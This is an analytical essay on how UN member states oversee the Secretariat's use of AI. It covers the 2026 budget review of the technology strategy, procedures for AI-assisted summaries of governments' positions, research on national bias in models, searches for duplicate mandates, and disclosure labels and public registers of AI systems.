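Member states can together question Secretariat officials, attach conditions and withhold money, although no single state can order the Secretariat to switch off a chatbot. They last used these collective powers on the UN's technology strategy between January and April 2026.

The Secretary-General's report, A/80/558, covered January to June 2025. ACABQ questioned the chief information technology officer and other officials, received the last written answers on 26 January 2026 and issued its own report on 4 February. The Fifth Committee debated both reports on 23 February and then negotiated in closed meetings. On 27 March the committee took up a draft resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on 15 April as resolution 80/253.

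ACABQ complained above all that states could not tell whether the strategy was working. The Secretary-General's plan lists 103 projects from 23 entities but groups them under headings that do not match the strategy's goals. The report also drops the performance indicators the Secretariat proposed the year before. For AI, it gives only counts of activity, such as users and licences.

The Secretariat told ACABQ that it had shortened its reports because of the cash crisis and so could not explain how it had met each request. Member states therefore learn less about AI because of the same shortage of money that makes it attractive.

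ACABQ also objected that the Secretariat had not finished its accountability framework for technology. The framework should define the responsibilities of the chief information technology officer, who sets the overall direction, and of heads of department, who manage their own systems. The Assembly had expected it by mid-2025. Officials blamed long consultations for the delay and promised to give it to an internal steering committee in the first quarter of 2026. Until the framework is in force, if a department's chatbot misstates a government's position, it is unclear whether the department or the technology office should answer to that government.

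States also can't see what AI costs them. At ACABQ's request, the Secretariat reported total technology spending of $509.1 million in 2023 and $444.2 million in 2024. It broke these totals down by source of funds, so they don't show AI spending separately, and said that its systems cannot yet report costs by activity. The technology office now reviews the technology budgets of 90 per cent of entities on the regular budget, up from 71 per cent in 2023. It could partly fix the problem by asking those entities to list AI licences and development separately.

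The reporting cycle is slow for a technology that changes every few months. In February 2026, delegates were discussing AI figures from June 2025. If the next report arrives in autumn 2027, as the Secretariat prefers, they will have waited more than a year and a half for new figures. A two-page table of AI tools, costs and known errors every six months would be more useful than a longer report every two years.

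The Secretariat's deputy controller, Maria Costa, told the Fifth Committee about trials that let users question data from Umoja, the UN's administrative system, in ordinary language. According to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2026), the Secretariat is working to add this to its portal for member states, which would give them a more direct way to get information.

With an AI portal, a delegate from a three-person mission could find out how many staff the UN hired from each region without waiting for a report. But two delegates might ask about "staff" and receive different totals because the software counted consultants for only one of them. In a budget negotiation, each could accuse the other of inventing figures. The portal should show the definition, the date and the underlying table with every answer.

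### What governments have said

Several governments discussed AI at the February meeting, and none opposed its use. The Republic of Korea described it as a way to streamline administration and analyse data, and asked for a coherent governance framework soon. The Group of 77 (2026), which negotiates together with China for developing countries, wanted rules that balance innovation with risk management, data protection and cybersecurity. It called the accountability framework "a central outstanding element of the strategy".

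| State or group | Position on the Secretariat's technology |
|---|---|
| Republic of Korea | AI can improve efficiency if the UN uses it responsibly |
| Group of 77 and China | Coherent AI rules, a finished accountability framework, clearer evidence of gains |
| Bahamas | Modernisation must strengthen states' oversight; AI needs safeguards |
| Dominican Republic | Clearer governance and accountability to member states; no mention of AI |
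| United States | Less duplication, cost discipline and demonstrated benefits; no mention of AI |
| European Union | The technology strategy is central to the UN's work; no mention of AI |
| Russia (November 2026) | AI is a tool in the user's hands and does not replace people |

The United States and the EU said nothing about AI, but that does not show that they approve of the Secretariat's use of it or don't care. Individual states had three minutes each to speak and groups had five, in a session that also covered travel, staffing and a cash crisis. The American demand for demonstrated benefits applies to AI as much as to any other technology, and the Secretariat would struggle to meet it with its current measurements.

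Kirill Logvinov, who heads the Russian foreign ministry's department for international organisations, set out Russia's position. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti, he said that, "as far as we know", the UN uses AI for translation, short overviews of meetings, drafting and editing, preliminary analysis of documents, and searching for information. UN officials describe the same uses. Logvinov's qualifier may just be a diplomat's caution, but the public hub of UN projects mostly leaves out everyday office use, so even a permanent member of the Security Council would struggle to check such a list.

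At the end of the session, the European Union regretted that most items, including the UN's wider accountability system, had ended in deferral or no action (*EU Statement*, 2026). The technology strategy was one of the few subjects on which delegations agreed. Delegations finished overnight, and the chair thanked them for accepting provisional texts in English only (UN Transcripts, *Quinta Comisión, 27ª sesión plenaria*, 2026). The General Assembly then adopted the resolution on the strategy without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Information and communications technology strategy*, 2026).

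Adoption without a vote means no delegation objected strongly enough to force one. It does not show what each delegation gave up in the closed negotiations, or how much support any particular use of AI has.

States agree much less about the UN's role in governing AI elsewhere. On 25 November 2026 another Assembly committee approved a draft on that subject by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the EU had objected to the text, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The dispute has not so far extended to the Secretariat's own use of AI, but it easily could if, for example, the Secretariat used an American or Chinese model to summarise the two sides' arguments.

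### Summarising sixty governments' views

The General Assembly often asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on a question and report them. Suppose 60 of the 193 member states give their views on a possible treaty. Twelve with large foreign ministries send 15 pages each, and the other 48 send two pages each.

Suppose the secretariat receives 276 pages of submissions from member states, and 180 of those pages come from twelve governments, a fifth of the group. A model that gives each argument space in proportion to its length would devote 65 per cent of the summary to those twelve. The summary would misrepresent a group in which every state is formally equal, even though nothing in it would be false.

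Words like "most" and "many" are just as sensitive. If 28 of the 60 governments favour a treaty, "most states" is wrong. "Many states" is correct, but so is "many states did not support a treaty". A delegation that wants a treaty will spend years quoting whichever phrase helps it, so the secretariat should publish the count.

Models have also tended to leave out conditions when summarising. Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to state a finding too broadly. The same error could turn "we would support a treaty with inspections" into "supports a treaty". Newer models may do better, but a secretariat should test this on its own documents, because a government's whole position often depends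 on the condition.

Two government trials used material closer to this task. In early 2024 Australia's securities regulator had Llama 2, an early open-weight model, summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that AI was involved scored its summaries at 47 per cent and staff summaries at 81 per cent. In 2025 the British government reported that its tool Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a water industry review into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

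The trials do not contradict each other, because they used models of very different ages and tested different tasks. A few mistakes are acceptable when sorting 50,000 comments by theme, since no single comment matters much, but when the work covers the positions of 60 governments, every mistake offends a government that is represented in the room.

A secretariat can still save time by using AI to find the answers and leaving the wording to officials:

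1. An official writes the questions that the summary will answer, such as "Does the government support a binding treaty, and on what conditions?"
2. The model fills in a table, with the exact passage that supports each entry.
3. An official who reads the original language compares every entry with its passage and looks for conditions elsewhere in the reply.
4. Each mission receives its own entry and has a week to correct it.
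5. The official writes the summary from the corrected table and publishes the full replies with it.

At 15 minutes per government, step three takes 15 hours. Step four builds the most trust because the people who know each position best can check it before anyone else reads it. This check should cover only the entry's accuracy, or governments will use it to improve their arguments after seeing how the debate is going.

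### Whether models favour some countries

Even with a fair procedure, the model may describe some countries more favourably than others. Researchers using several methods have found differences in how models describe countries, mostly in models that companies have since replaced.

For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic put 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys to a language model. Its answers were closer to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries than to those of people elsewhere. Asking in another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the views of that language's speakers, so a secretariat cannot rely on writing its prompts in Arabic, for example, to correct a Western slant.

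The language of a question can change a model's answer. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2024), Li, Haider and Callison-Burch asked models who owns each of 251 disputed territories, using the languages of its claimants, 49 languages in all. The same model could assign a territory to different countries depending on the language. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues had models describe about 4,000 political figures in the six UN languages. The moral judgements in these descriptions varied with the region where the developers work and, for a single model, with the language of the question.

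Differences in a model's advice may matter more than differences in its tone. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). The models often recommended less escalation and intervention when they advised China or Russia than when they advised the United States or Britain. An official who consults a chatbot in a crisis could get different options depending on which government is involved, and would have no reason to suspect it.

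*Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a model rated the urgency of the same simulated crisis very differently depending on the language. If a humanitarian office used such a model to rank appeals, a village might wait longer for food because of the language its report was written in.

Governments also test each other's models. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The result may well be right, but China will not accept an American agency as the judge of which narratives are misleading, and the US government would reject a Chinese test of American models for the same reason.

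A secretariat therefore needs its own test. Swapping country names is a good one because nobody has to decide which country is right. Staff take 100 passages from governments' statements, change only the country, and have the model summarise both versions. In a hypothetical result, the model writes that country A "claims" something in 30 summaries and that country B "claims" it in 10, and uses "states" in the rest. The gap is too large to be chance and the passages differ only in the country named, so the model is treating the two countries differently.

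Staff should also run the same passages through the model in all six languages and repeat both tests after each update. Officials from several regions should choose the passages, and the secretariat should publish the results.

Human officials have national biases too. The UN Charter's rule on wide geographical recruitment partly protects against those biases, because colleagues from different countries have different ones and correct each other's drafts. That protection weakens if they all start from drafts by the same model. Using models from developers in two or three regions for sensitive work would restore some variety, provided officials examine where the models' drafts differ and don't just pick the version they like.

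### Looking for duplicate mandates

AI is well suited to searching the many mandates, or tasks, that states have given the UN. An initial count in 2025 found more than 3,600 for the Secretariat alone. As part of the UN80 reforms, the Secretary-General is to identify mandates that are inactive, duplicate others or have already been carried out. The General Assembly is due to consider the results by the end of March 2027, according to IISD's *UNGA Strengthens Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review*.

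Looking for duplicates among 3,600 texts means comparing about 6.5 million pairs (3,600 × 3,599 ÷ 2), which no team of officials could do. A model could, but even a very accurate one would raise many false alarms. Suppose 500 pairs are real duplicates and the model finds 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other pairs, that adds about 6,480 false alarms, and only 6.5 per cent of the flagged pairs would be real duplicates. Checking all the flagged pairs at ten minutes each would take about 1,150 hours, which is a lot of work but possible.

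Similar wording is poor evidence that a mandate is redundant. The UN General Assembly has called for an end to the US embargo against Cuba almost every year since 1992, in much the same words. A model would flag these resolutions as duplicates, but their sponsors repeat them to show that most members still oppose the embargo. A mandate to help small islands after hurricanes may also look inactive in a year without hurricanes but still be needed.

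The Secretariat should use AI only to suggest pairs of mandates and leave decisions about them to the Assembly. It should publish the criteria and every pair the model flagged, including those that officials rejected, and count how often the model flags mandates from each group of states. If it flags those of developing countries twice as often, the cause might be a biased prompt, or these countries may have sponsored more of the repeated texts. Delegations will ask about the cause, so the Secretariat should investigate it beforehand.

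In February the Maldives warned against reforms that shift administrative work from the Secretariat to delegations, which hurts small missions most. AI could easily cause such a shift. The Secretariat might use it to produce the list of suspected duplicates in an afternoon, but a mission with three diplomats would still have to read the list and defend the mandates its country needs. The Secretariat could help by sending each mission the entries on mandates it sponsored and allowing enough time to reply.

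### Labels and what they do to trust

WHO already requires a label on unreviewed AI translations, and the peacekeeping department requires one on AI-generated cartoons and diagrams. In most experiments labels reduce trust, although they ought to increase it because openness is part of a fair procedure.

Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Students, for example, trusted a professor about 16 per cent less if the professor disclosed using AI for grading. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. An office that expects journalists or staff to reveal its use of AI eventually will therefore lose less trust by disclosing it first.

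The wording of the label also matters. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Readers rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, though labelling a headline false lowered its rating three times as much. The AI label lowered ratings mainly because readers assumed AI had written the whole article without human help.

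A secretariat should describe what the software did, because readers may assume the worst if a label says only "Prepared with AI". A better label for a summary of governments' views would be: "AI extracted positions from 60 replies. Officials checked each against the original, and missions reviewed their own entries." The label must be true, and the secretariat should keep the records to prove it.

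Readers may trust a labelled text less and still adopt its conclusions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and labelling them as AI-generated made no significant difference. A label therefore does little to protect a delegate from a slanted summary, and it cannot replace checking by the secretariat.

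People who report to their funders have a particular reason not to disclose that they use AI. Ali and colleagues surveyed 89 volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a local aid network, and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 49 used generative AI in this work. Some interviewees feared that AI-assisted reports would damage their credibility with donors, who pay for the food and medicine. The study does not show that donors would react this way, but the fear alone could discourage disclosure. A UN agency that reports to the governments funding it is in a similar position, though with far more protection. Donors could help by stating which uses they accept.

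Readers need to know if AI selected, summarised or translated a document's content, or ranked countries in it, because these steps can change the meaning in ways readers cannot see. Using AI to correct an official's spelling does not need a label. The Geneva staff union says almost everyone at the UN uses AI, so labelling every document prepared with its help would soon become pointless.

### Public registers

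A label covers one document, while a public register lists the AI systems an organisation uses, ideally with their purpose, owner, data and risks. National governments have had trouble keeping their registers complete.

In a survey for the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which only 5 per cent were in the public algorithm register. Britain has required central government departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since February 2024, but there were only 33 records by January 2025, according to the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee. Canada's first federal register, published in November 2025, lists about 400 systems from 42 institutions. The American inventories are much larger, but agencies have also left systems and safeguards out of them.

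Each government counts different things, so these figures cannot be used to rank the countries. The Dutch figure includes some experiments, for example, while the British duty covers only tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with it directly. The Dutch figure is the most informative because the auditors asked organisations about both registered and unregistered AI systems, although they relied on the organisations' own answers. Without such a survey, nobody can tell whether a register is short because the government uses little AI or because systems are missing from it.

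The UN Secretariat could build a useful register quickly because it already reviews pilot uses and knows which tools it licenses. Each entry could give the tool, the supplier, the task, the responsible office, the date of the last test and whether any output reaches member states. The Secretariat could withhold details that would help an attacker, and list security tools by category only. OIOS, its internal oversight office, could then choose five departments a year and compare their entries with the software installed on their computers and listed on their invoices.

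Governments would probably use such a register to object to particular suppliers. That is a drawback, but they could raise the same objections if the register leaked, and the Secretariat would then also have to explain why it had not shared it.

### What nobody has tested on diplomats

The experiments on AI labels involved students, employees, investors and members of the public. Delegates, by contrast, read for a living, have instructions from their capitals and know that any text may serve somebody's interests. A label might affect them less because they already distrust the document, or more because it gives them a convenient reason to reject a conclusion their government dislikes.

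These experiments also do not show whether a label makes delegates check the original documents, whether the reaction depends on the country that developed the model, or whether it fades once AI summaries become routine. The answers could differ between a large mission, which can have an expert reread the submissions, and a small one that has only the summary.

The Secretariat could run a small trial, inviting one delegate from each of the 193 missions to read a summary on a fictional subject that contains a planted error. It would draw lots to decide which of two labels each delegate sees, then ask whether they trust the summary and record whether they open the original submissions. With two groups of about 96, the margin of error on the difference between them would be around 14 percentage points, so the trial would detect only large effects. Participation would have to be voluntary and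 anonymous, because ambassadors would not want the results to show which missions missed the error.
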